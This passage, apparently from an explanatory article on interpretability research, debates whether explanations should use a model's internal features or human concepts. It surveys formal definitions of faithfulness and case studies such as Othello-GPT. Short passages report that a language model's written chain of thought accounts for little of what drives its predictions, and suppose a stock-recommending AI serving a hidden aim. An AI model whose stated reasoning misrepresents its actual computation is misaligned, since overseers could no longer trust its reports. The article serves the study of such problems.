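# Whether explanations of AI models must use the model's own features, and how interpretability is measured

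## What the dispute is about

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, why a trained model gives its outputs. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should use the variables the model computes with or the categories people already think in. The model acquires its variables in training, and nobody chooses or names them. People may be unable to understand an accurate explanation that uses these variables, but an explanation that uses familiar categories may misdescribe what the model computes.

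Take an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into classes, and suppose it labels a photo "zebra". Someone asks why and gets three explanations. One is a heat map, a copy of the photo in which bright colours mark the pixels that most affected the score, mostly along the animal's flank. Another is a short sentence: "stripes mattered". The last is a formula. The zebra score was 0.8 times direction 4,117, plus 0.5 times direction 902, plus some smaller terms, where each "direction" is a pattern of activity inside the network that has a number and no name. (The numbers here are invented. The zebra is an example from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, who built a method for testing statements of the "stripes mattered" kind.)

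The heat map uses input features, the quantities that the model receives. Here they are pixels, but in other models they could be words or a patient's age. "Stripes" is a human concept, a category people already have and can name. The numbered directions are candidates for internal features, the variables that the network itself computes and uses between input and output. Kim and colleagues grouped pixels and internal values together, distinguished them only from human concepts, and described interpretation as a translation between the two. But the distinction between input features and internal ones matters too, because a heat map doesn't show what the network did with the pixels. A bright flank on the map is consistent with a network that detects stripes, short fur, or the curve of a horse's belly.

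### From pixels to an answer

The network receives the photo as a long list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The first layer computes many weighted sums of those numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. This produces a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that photo. Each later layer does the same to the list from the layer before it, until the last layer produces one score per class. The network picks the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the scores are mostly right. The procedure does not require the intermediate numbers to mean anything to a person.

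AI models compute many intermediate numbers. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned weights and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single image, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Language models work on pieces of text instead of pixels. Most are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each piece of text. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, so an activation partway through the model contains the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

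A neuron is one hidden unit of a network, and its output is one number in the activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal classifier in which each neuron would fire only for a specific visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog snout. Some neurons do behave roughly like that, but many others respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. In large language models, neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare.

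Researchers often study directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in an activation, and a single neuron is the special case where only one number has a nonzero weight. In a famous example from models that represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if the model had a direction for gender. There is also reason to expect models to store information along directions, because the next layer computes weighted sums and can extract that information in one step.

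Feature directions may not line up with neurons because, according to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If most features are absent most of the time (few photos contain a dog snout), a network can store many of them together with only occasional interference. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

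That demonstration used a toy model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more dimensions than they need.

Two tools for finding directions recur throughout the dispute. One is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained without a list of concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, sometimes millions of them, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few. People or language models then look at the inputs that trigger each direction most strongly and label it if they can. The formula in the zebra case could come from a tool like this.

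To build a probe, a researcher starts with a concept, collects activations from examples that have it and examples that lack it, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues did this with photos of striped things and random photos. Because their classifier was linear, it yielded a direction for "striped". A successful probe shows that the activation carries information about stripes, but not that the network uses that information. To test whether it does, the researcher can intervene on the activation, say by subtracting the stripe direction, and see whether the zebra score drops as the explanation predicts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes finding roles for the network's components from finding components for roles that people have already picked.

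Defining "features" as properties that people can understand would assume an answer to the dispute. Elhage and colleagues considered this definition and decided against it. If AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, had found an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first, but it would still be a feature. Barez and colleagues tie features to concepts, but they include concepts that have no natural human description.

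### Faithful, understandable, or both

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and understandability is how well a given person can follow and use the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a closely related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They complain that researchers keep conflating the two.

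In the zebra case, a printout of all 10 billion operations would be a complete explanation in the sense of Gilpin and colleagues, but no one could read it. The formula with numbered directions is far shorter, but its reader still would not know what direction 4,117 is.

An edge detector run over the photo would fail in the opposite way. This old image-processing routine marks sharp changes in brightness, so the stripes would stand out, but the picture would look the same whichever classifier it was supposed to explain. The blog post *Interpretability in ML* describes a comparison from the paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which an edge detector's output looked much like the heat maps from several explanation methods. Some of those methods also gave similar maps after the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without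 Explaining* (2026) restates the lesson that a method with that property explains nothing about the model.

"Stripes mattered" is harder to judge. It is easy to understand and may be true, but image models rely more than people do on texture, and they also rely on incidental patterns in their training data. Sharkey and colleagues mention models that recognise elephants by their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. If users of that fish classifier were told that "scales mattered", they would understand the explanation, but it would be false.

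Faithfulness also has two levels, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has output faithfulness, which they call behavioural, if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's own. The rule "striped and shaped like a horse, therefore zebra" might agree with the classifier on every test photo while the classifier computes something quite different.

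Output faithfulness is the easier one to test. An experimenter can build a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's output from the explanation alone, and count how often it agrees with the model. Or the experimenter can measure simulatability, which is how well a person predicts the model's output with or without the explanation. Neither test covers the model's steps between input and output.

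Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, because an explanation approximates the model, loses information, and will differ from the model on some inputs. They want researchers to measure faithfulness as a matter of degree. Faithfulness matters, they argue, because a judge who reads a risk score for reoffending with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it may be worse off than a judge with no account.

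### The positions

Researchers have answered the question of vocabulary in roughly six ways.

- Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations in the variables that the model itself computes with, since only those can match its steps.
- Kim and colleagues let the user choose a human concept and then measure how much the model's output depends on it.
- Builders of concept bottleneck models force the network to compute its answer through a layer of named human concepts, so that the two vocabularies should coincide by design.
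- Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should learn the model's concepts and coin new words for them.
- Another group trains language models to translate activations into ordinary sentences.
- Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task, such as catching dangerous behaviour, whatever words it uses.

These are not sealed camps. Been Kim is an author both of the stripes method and of the argument that existing words won't do.

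The dispute depends largely on how closely the model's variables match human concepts. If they matched completely, there would be no need to choose between them. Hewitt and colleagues assume that some concepts belong only to people, that others belong only to machines, and that even those that seem shared would differ on close inspection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. Both views can be true, because people can learn concepts they don't already have. But someone who accepts the assumption and rejects the conjecture has little reason to expect people to understand explanations in the model's own terms.

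### How the field got here

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable although the word had no agreed meaning. Lipton sorted its meanings into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. It covers whether a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each input, weight and step can be explained in plain terms, and whether the training algorithm comes with guarantees. Lipton calls the first of these "simulatability", a narrower sense of the word than the one above. Post-hoc explanation extracts useful information from a trained model, such as a caption, a heat map or a set of similar examples, without necessarily revealing how the model works.

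Lipton did not think simple models were automatically transparent, since a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Lipton also did not dismiss post-hoc explanations, which are the kind people give of their own decisions, but worried that they can mislead. For example, researchers trained a model to explain a game-playing agent's strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Such a model's explanations may sound right regardless of what the agent is actually doing.

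This led to a split between designing models to be understood and explaining them afterwards. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls these approaches intrinsic and post-hoc. Supporters of the intrinsic approach hold that only models designed to be explained can be explained faithfully. Supporters of the post-hoc approach consider this too restrictive. Their approach also matches industry practice, since most companies take a general-purpose model off the shelf and think about explanations later.

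Each side has a fair objection to the other. Post-hoc methods have no control over the model, so it is hard to ensure that their explanations are faithful. Intrinsic designs often constrain only part of the network. Attention, for example, puts a visible weight on each position in a text. In the older attention models, a heavy weight on a position need not mean that the word there mattered, because another network had already processed the text and could have mixed the words together. Attention still looked self-explanatory for a while. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs testing.

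Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a trained network, doesn't fit fully on either side. Like post-hoc explanation, it usually works on finished models, but it addresses Lipton's transparency question. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton was already examining what hidden units had learned, but the name comes from Chris Olah, whose "Circuits" articles of 2020 described neural networks as understandable features that connect into understandable algorithms. Sharkey and colleagues say the question changed from why a model made a particular decision to how it solves a whole class of problems. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

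The term "mechanistic interpretability" soon became ambiguous. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four uses, ranging from a strict one that requires a causal claim to a loose one that covers the entire field. They attribute the confusion to a divide between an older community of language researchers and a newer one that developed alongside it. Barez and colleagues report a further split among researchers motivated by safety. Some want a complete causal account of what a model computes, while others want tools for monitoring and steering models now, even without such an account. Many studies on both sides assume that understanding a model makes it safer, which Barez and colleagues consider largely untested.

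## Formal definitions of interpretability

Researchers have defined interpretability both in words and in mathematics. Some definitions compare only the answers a person and a model reach, so the vocabulary of an explanation hardly matters. It matters a great deal under definitions that also compare the steps taken to reach them.

### Definitions in words

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim gave the best-known definition of interpretability in 2017, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". It fits most uses of the word, but it doesn't specify which human, how to tell whether the terms are understandable, or whether the explanation has to be true. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a separate scheme for measuring interpretability, with three levels of evaluation.

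Tim Miller, drawing on the social sciences, defines interpretability as the "degree to which an observer can understand the cause of ...". The definition gives no unit for measuring that degree. "Cause" is also loose, because when a network labels a photo "zebra", the stripes in the photo, the network's weights and its training images are all causes of that answer. An earlier definition, by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo in 2016, is closer to a measurement. They called a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. This amounts to simulatability, which researchers can measure, but a user's correct predictions don't show whether the user knows how the method works.

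Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the world. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. In genomics, for instance, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different account of the same model, though the accounts should be consistent.

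The first two criteria often conflict. A deep network may fit complicated data better than a simple model but be harder to describe accurately. Murdoch and colleagues weigh the two criteria according to the user's purpose. Someone auditing a model for fairness, for example, may care more about descriptive accuracy than someone who only wants better predictions.

Only predictive accuracy has a standard measure, performance on held-out test data. Murdoch and colleagues consider average performance insufficient, because errors may concentrate in one class of cases. They also want stability under retraining, because a model that changes a lot when trained on slightly less data gives no consistent relationships to interpret. Descriptive accuracy has no formula. Computing it directly would require an independent account of what the model has learned, which is usually what the interpretation was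 supposed to provide. Measuring relevancy requires studying the audience.

### A model small enough to check

The formal definitions are easier to compare on a small invented model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The model first computes two internal features, OR (1 if at least one input is 1) and AND (1 if both are), and then outputs OR minus AND. A person who wants to know whether the same two inputs differ subtracts the second from the first and checks whether the result is zero.

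| Inputs | Model's OR and AND | Model's output | Person's subtraction | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

If 1 means "yes", the answers agree in every row. The intermediate values don't, because the model in effect counts the ones while the person notes which input is larger. For the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), the model's internal values are identical and the person's differ. For (0, 0) and (1, 1), the model's values differ and the person's are identical. Neither set of values can therefore be translated into the other.

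### Comparing the answers

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, treated interpretability as a relation between two systems that process information. Let A be a person and B a model, and fix a small number δ (delta). B is δ-interpretable by A on an input x if A can take x as an input too and their outputs are less than δ apart:

dist(A(x), B(x)) < δ

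Here "dist" is any suitable measure of distance, such as the difference between two numbers. Pan and Zhang score the model as a whole by *u*, the share of inputs that pass. A stricter δ tends to lower *u*, so the two numbers are meaningful only together.

The OR/AND model passes on all four inputs for any δ, so *u* is 1. Someone who instead asked "Is at least one input 1?" would disagree with the model only on the input (1, 1), so *u* would be 0.75. With δ set to 2, that person would pass on all four inputs, because two answers never differ by more than 1.

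This definition can confuse understanding a model with agreeing with it. Suppose a bank's model approves every loan application from an even-numbered postcode. Anyone can understand that rule, but nobody would judge applications that way. If A(x) is the person's own judgement, the model is barely interpretable under this definition. It is perfectly interpretable if A(x) is the person's prediction of the model's output, but the definition then becomes a test of simulatability. Pan and Zhang take A to be the human cognitive system and work with image recognition, where the person's own answer is usually right. The definition is less suitable for models that outperform their users.

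They intended this version for black boxes, where only outputs are visible. For models whose intermediate results are also visible, they add the requirement that each of these results lie within δ of some result in the person's own sequence, in the same order. The person's sequence may include extra steps. The OR/AND model fails this requirement because the person never has anything like the pair of values "1, 1" in mind.

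This version is also asymmetric. A second person might see at a glance that two inputs differ, without any intermediate result. That person's sequence contains only the inputs and the answer, which are also in the model's sequence. So the person is interpretable by the model, but not vice versa.

Pan and Zhang concluded that nobody could apply the step-by-step version directly, because nobody can write down the steps a person follows. A person may recognise a handwritten 4 as two crossing strokes, as a stroke attached to a plus sign, or just as a 4. There may be endless ways to recognise it, with no equations for any of them. Pan and Zhang therefore trained networks layer by layer and showed a user how each neuron responded to sample images. The user kept the neurons that seemed to match a meaningful concept, and training continued until the user had kept every neuron or found no new ones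 to keep. In practice, their formal definition relied on a user's judgement of what is meaningful, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's position.

### Translating between model and person

A model's inputs and outputs are numbers, and people mostly don't reason in those. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, added a translation between the two. They call their criterion inference equivariance, and it compares two routes from the model's input to the person's answer:

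```
model's input   --- run the model --->   model's output
      |                                        |
  translate                                translate
      v                                        v
person's input  --- person reasons --->  person's answer
```

One route runs the model and translates its output. The other translates the input and lets the person reason. If m is the model, h the person's reasoning and τ (tau) the translation, the model is interpretable to that person when, for every input x,

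τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Mathematicians then say that the diagram commutes. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, a model receives two numbers describing a picture of a digit and outputs 1 or 0. A user reads the first number as "it is a one", the second as "it is red" and the output as "it is even". For a zero that isn't red, the numbers are 0 and 0, and the model outputs 1, meaning "even". By the other route, the user reads the two numbers as "not a one, not red", concludes that the digit is a zero, and also answers "even".

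Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user, so their definition is informative only for a specified user. They also treat interpretability as a matter of degree, since the diagram may commute on some inputs but not others.

In their account, a concept is a label together with the set of things it applies to. A translation is sound if the new label applies to the same things as the old one. Translating "red" into the Latin *rubrum* is sound, but translating it into *unum*, "one", is not, because "one" does not apply to every red thing.

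A diagram can commute even when the translation is wrong. In the OR/AND model, a person who reads an input of 1 as "on" and 0 as "off" can reach the model's answer on all four inputs by asking whether the two switches are in different positions. If the person instead reads 1 as "off" and 0 as "on", the diagram still commutes, because flipping both switches doesn't affect whether they differ. An experimenter who looks only at answers therefore cannot tell which reading is right. Barbiero and colleagues call such a case a reasoning shortcut, and resolving it requires extra information. A designer can fix the meanings before training, or a researcher can compare the model's values with labelled examples afterwards, for instance with a probe.

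### The cost of checking every input

The definition covers every possible input, and a model with D yes-or-no variables has 2^D possible inputs. The OR/AND model needs four checks, but a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. Checking them all at a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years. Checking only the training examples is feasible, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs.

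Barbiero and colleagues propose checking a smaller set of concepts instead of the raw inputs. Suppose there are K concepts, with K much smaller than D, and once their values are known, no pixel adds information about the output (formally, I(Y; X_j | C) = 0 for every input X_j, where Y is the output and C the set of concepts). Then 2^K checks are enough, or 1,024 for ten yes-or-no concepts. Each check covers all the images that share those concept values. Their main theorem is that the number of checks needed grows more slowly than exponentially in D if and only if such a set of concepts exists and the translation is sound for each concept and for the output.

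The theorem assumes that the model's "striped" applies to the same photos as the user's "striped". That assumption is again about all possible photos, so the difficulty remains. In practice, researchers train the model's concepts to match human labels on a finite set of examples, so the guarantee is only as good as that match.

The conditions also allow empty explanations. In the OR/AND example, the single concept "the inputs are different" is smaller than the two inputs and keeps everything relevant to the answer. But this concept is the answer itself, so an explanation built on it would only restate it.

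When the definition includes intermediate concepts, both the model's answers and its translated concepts must match the user's. If the model's concepts are OR and AND and the user's is subtraction, the model fails the test because no translation exists between them. If the user thinks in terms of "at least one" and "both", the same model passes.

### A definition with a blank for the user

Kevin Murphy wrote in a 2023 textbook that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. Barbiero and colleagues quote this view as one they want to overcome, but they don't claim to have a universal definition either. They argue, in effect, that a definition relative to a user is enough, because once the user is specified, whether a model is interpretable to that user is a mathematical question.

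Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) developed this reply into a general method in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. A researcher first writes down premises about what the intended user can understand. The researcher then turns each premise into a symmetry, which is a statement that some change to the input or the model must leave something else unchanged. Each symmetry becomes a constraint, a quantity that is zero when the symmetry holds. The constraints can serve as a score for an existing model, a penalty during training, or a plan for the architecture. Different premises give different theories of interpretability.

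They develop the recipe for a user with a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how far each word applies, and limited time. The premise of *concept alignment* is that the model and the user mean the same thing by each word. Earlier methods usually tried to match the user's scores, but here only the order of the scores has to match. If the user thinks an enlarged apple is bigger than the original, the model's "size" score must also go up, by any amount.

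This test is easy to run. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image of a digit, each redder than the last, and tested three models that handle both images and text. They asked Moondream2 and Qwen2 which of two images was redder. For CLIP, they compared its internal representations of the images with that of the word "red". All three models often got the order wrong, and Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes gave contradictory answers when the images swapped sides. But when the researchers ignored Moondream2's answers and sorted the images by the nearest reference image in its activations, they got the order exactly right, so the activations contained information about redness that the answers did not reflect.

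Another premise, *concept-prediction dependency*, is that the output may change only when some concept changes. To measure violations, Barbiero and colleagues look at the directions in which a tiny change to the input would move the output, and calculate how much of them falls within the directions that move some concept:

violation = 1 − ‖CᵀF‖² / k

The columns of F are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions affecting the output, and the columns of C do the same for the concepts. A violation of 0 means that the concepts account for every small change in the output, and 1 means that they account for none. The paper applies this measure to chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out alongside its answer. For the model Qwen2.5, the violation was consistently above 0.8, so the written reasoning accounted for little of what would change the prediction, at least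 for small changes.

The last premise, *hypothesis space alignment*, limits how the model may combine concepts. A rule with a thousand conditions could be too complex for anyone to understand, even if it used only familiar words. The researcher therefore picks a family of functions that the user can understand. If the family is linear functions, the test is whether the average of the outputs the same small distance above and below any point equals the output at that point, which is true for a straight line but not for a curve.

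Whether the OR/AND model counts as interpretable depends on the terms the user knows. The model fails for a user who knows only "the first input is 1" and "the second input is 1", and who can follow only weighted sums. In any weighted sum of these terms, the outputs for 0, 0 and 1, 1 add up to the same total as those for 0, 1 and 1, 0, but the model's totals are 0 and 2. The same model passes if the user has the terms "at least one" and "both", because it is a weighted sum of those terms with weights of 1 and −1.

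When used as a score, the dependency premise only requires that the concepts determine the output, so it doesn't test whether the model computes them. The OR/AND model outputs 1 exactly when the person's subtraction gives a nonzero difference. The subtraction therefore determines the output, and the model satisfies the premise for a concept it never computes. Concepts become steps in the model's computation only if the designer routes the computation through them, as in concept bottleneck models.

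Barbiero and colleagues also conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models, but their evidence is weaker than this claim. They trained small language models on simple stories, with 623 concepts between the input and the next word. The version that used only concepts had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a second channel for information that the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. But the output then depends on more than the concepts, which violates the dependency premise, and turning the residual off leaves an interpretable part about as inaccurate as the concept-only version.

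The user-relative approach only partly answers Murphy. It makes interpretability measurable for a stated user, but mathematics does not determine which user to choose, and two researchers with different users in mind can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. Barbiero and colleagues leave the choice of premises to user studies, and they say it remains unclear whether their three premises cover everything interpretability involves.

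### Comparing the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the model instead of the user. They assume that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can find, and they define explanatory faithfulness by how closely a proposed explanation matches it. An explanation, run as an algorithm, produces an intermediate value s_i for each layer i of the model. The model produces an activation x_i at that layer. The explanation is faithful, for inputs drawn from a distribution D, to the extent that

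s_i ≈ x_i at every layer i

The person's account of the OR/AND model fails this test. For the inputs 0, 1, it gives an intermediate value of −1, while the model's intermediate values are 1 and 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. The person's algorithm differs from the model's, although both achieve the same goal, and explanatory faithfulness concerns the algorithm.

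The explanation "Check whether at least one input is 1, check whether both are, and subtract" would pass, and it is in plain English and uses concepts everybody has. So a faithful explanation doesn't have to use unfamiliar concepts, provided people already have words for what the model computes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this definition in words, without a distance or a threshold for "closely match", so it is less exact than the formula above makes it look. It also has no counterpart to τ. Suppose someone explains the OR/AND model by counting the ones and answering "yes" if the count is exactly one. The counts 0, 1 and 2 carry the same information as the pairs "0, 0", "1, 0" and "1, 1". Whether the explanation matches the model depends on how much translation one allows, and with enough translation almost anything could match.

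Faithfulness is not enough for a good explanation either. A full printout of the network's calculations matches every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi even count it as a proof that the model gives its output, but they want explanations that compress the calculations.

They also agree with Barbiero's groups that the user matters. The best explanation depends on which concepts its readers already have and what they want to do with it. A safety guarantee, for example, calls for more precision than a rough adjustment. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that the interpreter also chooses the metric. But the user has a smaller role here, because the activations to be matched are the same for all readers, even though readers may differ over which faithful explanation is best.

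### Which side has to change

Pan and Zhang's step-by-step version and explanatory faithfulness are nearly the same condition, since each requires two sequences of intermediate results to be close. They differ in which sequence is the standard. Pan and Zhang use the human sequence and retrain the model if the two don't match, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the model's sequence, so the researcher has to find a better explanation instead. The Standard Interpretable Model resembles Pan and Zhang's version in this respect, since the user's vocabulary stays fixed and the remedy for a failed constraint is usually a different model.

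The choice of definition therefore partly decides whether explanations must use the model's own features. A definition that compares only answers gives no reason to prefer "OR minus AND" to "the inputs are different", so someone using it will naturally choose the account that people find easier. Explanatory faithfulness, however, rules out explaining an existing model with human concepts unless the model computes them.

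The preference has practical consequences when somebody alters the model. If an engineer fixes the AND feature at 0, the output for the inputs 1, 1 changes from 0 to 1. Someone with the OR/AND account can predict this change, but someone who knows only that the model detects whether its inputs differ cannot, because nothing in that account corresponds to the AND feature. The simpler account is just as good for someone who will only ever run the unaltered model on those four inputs.

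In this toy model, the faithful account is also readable because OR and AND have familiar names. The other half of the dispute is whether the same is true of a network with billions of weights. Definitions can't settle this empirical question, because the answer depends on what the network's internal features are.

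## The case for explaining with the model's own features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the observation that a network must have learned something more general than a list of answers if it answers correctly on inputs it never saw in training. Their example of a general pattern is a pendulum. Nobody needs to store its position at every moment, because an equation and a starting point are enough to calculate it. Training data contains patterns like this because the world does, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns them. A network can also memorise randomly labelled data, but then it has learned no pattern it can apply to new cases.

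They argue that a network produces its outputs because of what it has learned, so its weights and activations already contain an explanation. They call this the ur-explanation ("ur-" is the German prefix for "original"), and it consists of the network's computations over its learned representations. Researchers can therefore discover this explanation or get it wrong. An account in terms other than those representations may match every output anyone has checked and still misdescribe how the network produced them.

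A model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check that an explanation always gives the right output. If that could be checked, some people might accept a just-so story. An explanation based on matching outputs either leaves out large groups of inputs or lumps different ones together, so it is a poor guide to unusual cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an AI that recommends a stock. Its track record is some reason to follow the tip, but it doesn't rule out that this particular recommendation serves some other aim.

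Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to argue that these internal explanations are real. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to neural networks, which predict new data so well that their internal variables probably correspond to something in the world. They also apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. An explanation that predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions is probably close to what the network does.

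The argument about networks is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that recognises fish by the fishermen's fingers will do well on any test set of anglers' photos. The case for using the model's own features doesn't depend on that argument. The faithful explanation of this classifier is that it detects fingers, even though fingers are a bad way to identify fish in general. The argument about researchers' explanations matters more, and experiments can test it.

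### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Chris Olah used the name "mechanistic interpretability" because he wanted colleagues whom heat maps had put off interpretability research to reconsider the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote him as saying that the goal was to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms". Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this goal into a definition with four conditions.

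- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network, not the product around it. A chatbot also contains software that picks words from the network's probabilities, and often tools and extra prompts.
- *Ontic*: it refers only to things that exist in the network. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" fails this condition, because there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" is a law, but it isn't a mechanism. "The atoms vibrate more, so the average space between them grows" is one.
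- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

The ontic condition matters most in the dispute over vocabulary. "Stripes mattered" can meet it only if the zebra classifier has a variable for stripes, and even then it describes only one step of the process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore don't count explanations in human concepts as mechanistic. They also exclude explanations that rely on a model's written reasoning, because those concern the whole system. They add that other approaches may still be useful, and that their own definition has a drawback, because people deal with systems, and an account of the network alone may explain little about a system with many interacting parts.

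They use three criteria from Jacqueline Harding to decide whether a variable is real. The activations must carry information about the variable, which probes test, and the network must use that information, which interventions test. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the input. For example, if a researcher inserts the activation pattern for stripes while the network processes an image of a plain horse, the network should treat the horse as striped.

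### Othello: whose disc is it?

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any line of the opponent's discs they trap to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. It learned to continue lists of moves such as "A4" without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still just 0.02% for a version whose training data excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

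Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square from the activations as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, did badly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, and it was under 29% even on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got the error rate down to 1.7%. The team concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

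The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a powerful probe might itself be computing the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler answer by keeping the linear probe and changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the player about to move.

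| Probe and labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tried | 0.4% |

The reason is the same as in the OR/AND example. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. So its colour depends on whether two yes-or-no facts agree, and no weighted sum can compute that. Predicting legal moves doesn't require colour either, since they depend only on which discs belong to the player to move.

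Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added the "mine" direction to the activations for a square that held one of the opponent's discs and compared the model's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal if that disc were flipped. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it.

Li and colleagues had already done nearly as well with their non-linear probe, at 0.12, so interventions alone would not have shown that "black or white" was the wrong vocabulary. The better evidence is that a weighted sum is enough to read "mine or yours" from the model, and that some of the model's attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) attend only to one player's moves.

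Later work mostly confirmed the finding. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The linear "mine or yours" probe reached 99% accuracy and recovered 92% of what the flips add. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer version of the model also represented the board linearly in its activations, and about 95% of its moves were legal. But interventions showed that the one-layer version didn't use this representation to choose its moves, while a four-layer version did.

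*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) repeats the usual summary, that the model updates its internal representation of the board and then works out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had also tested this by checking which was complete at an earlier layer, and found that from about the middle of the game it was often the moves. They suspect that the model has simpler shortcuts for nearly full boards. The usual account was therefore falsifiable, and the test showed that it was incomplete.

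With Othello-GPT, researchers first chose the wrong human concept when a better one was available. They found the better one, the everyday distinction between "mine" and "yours", by studying the model.

### Addition on a circle

Earlier that year, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 plus 20 makes 7. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, but the network learned to use trigonometry.

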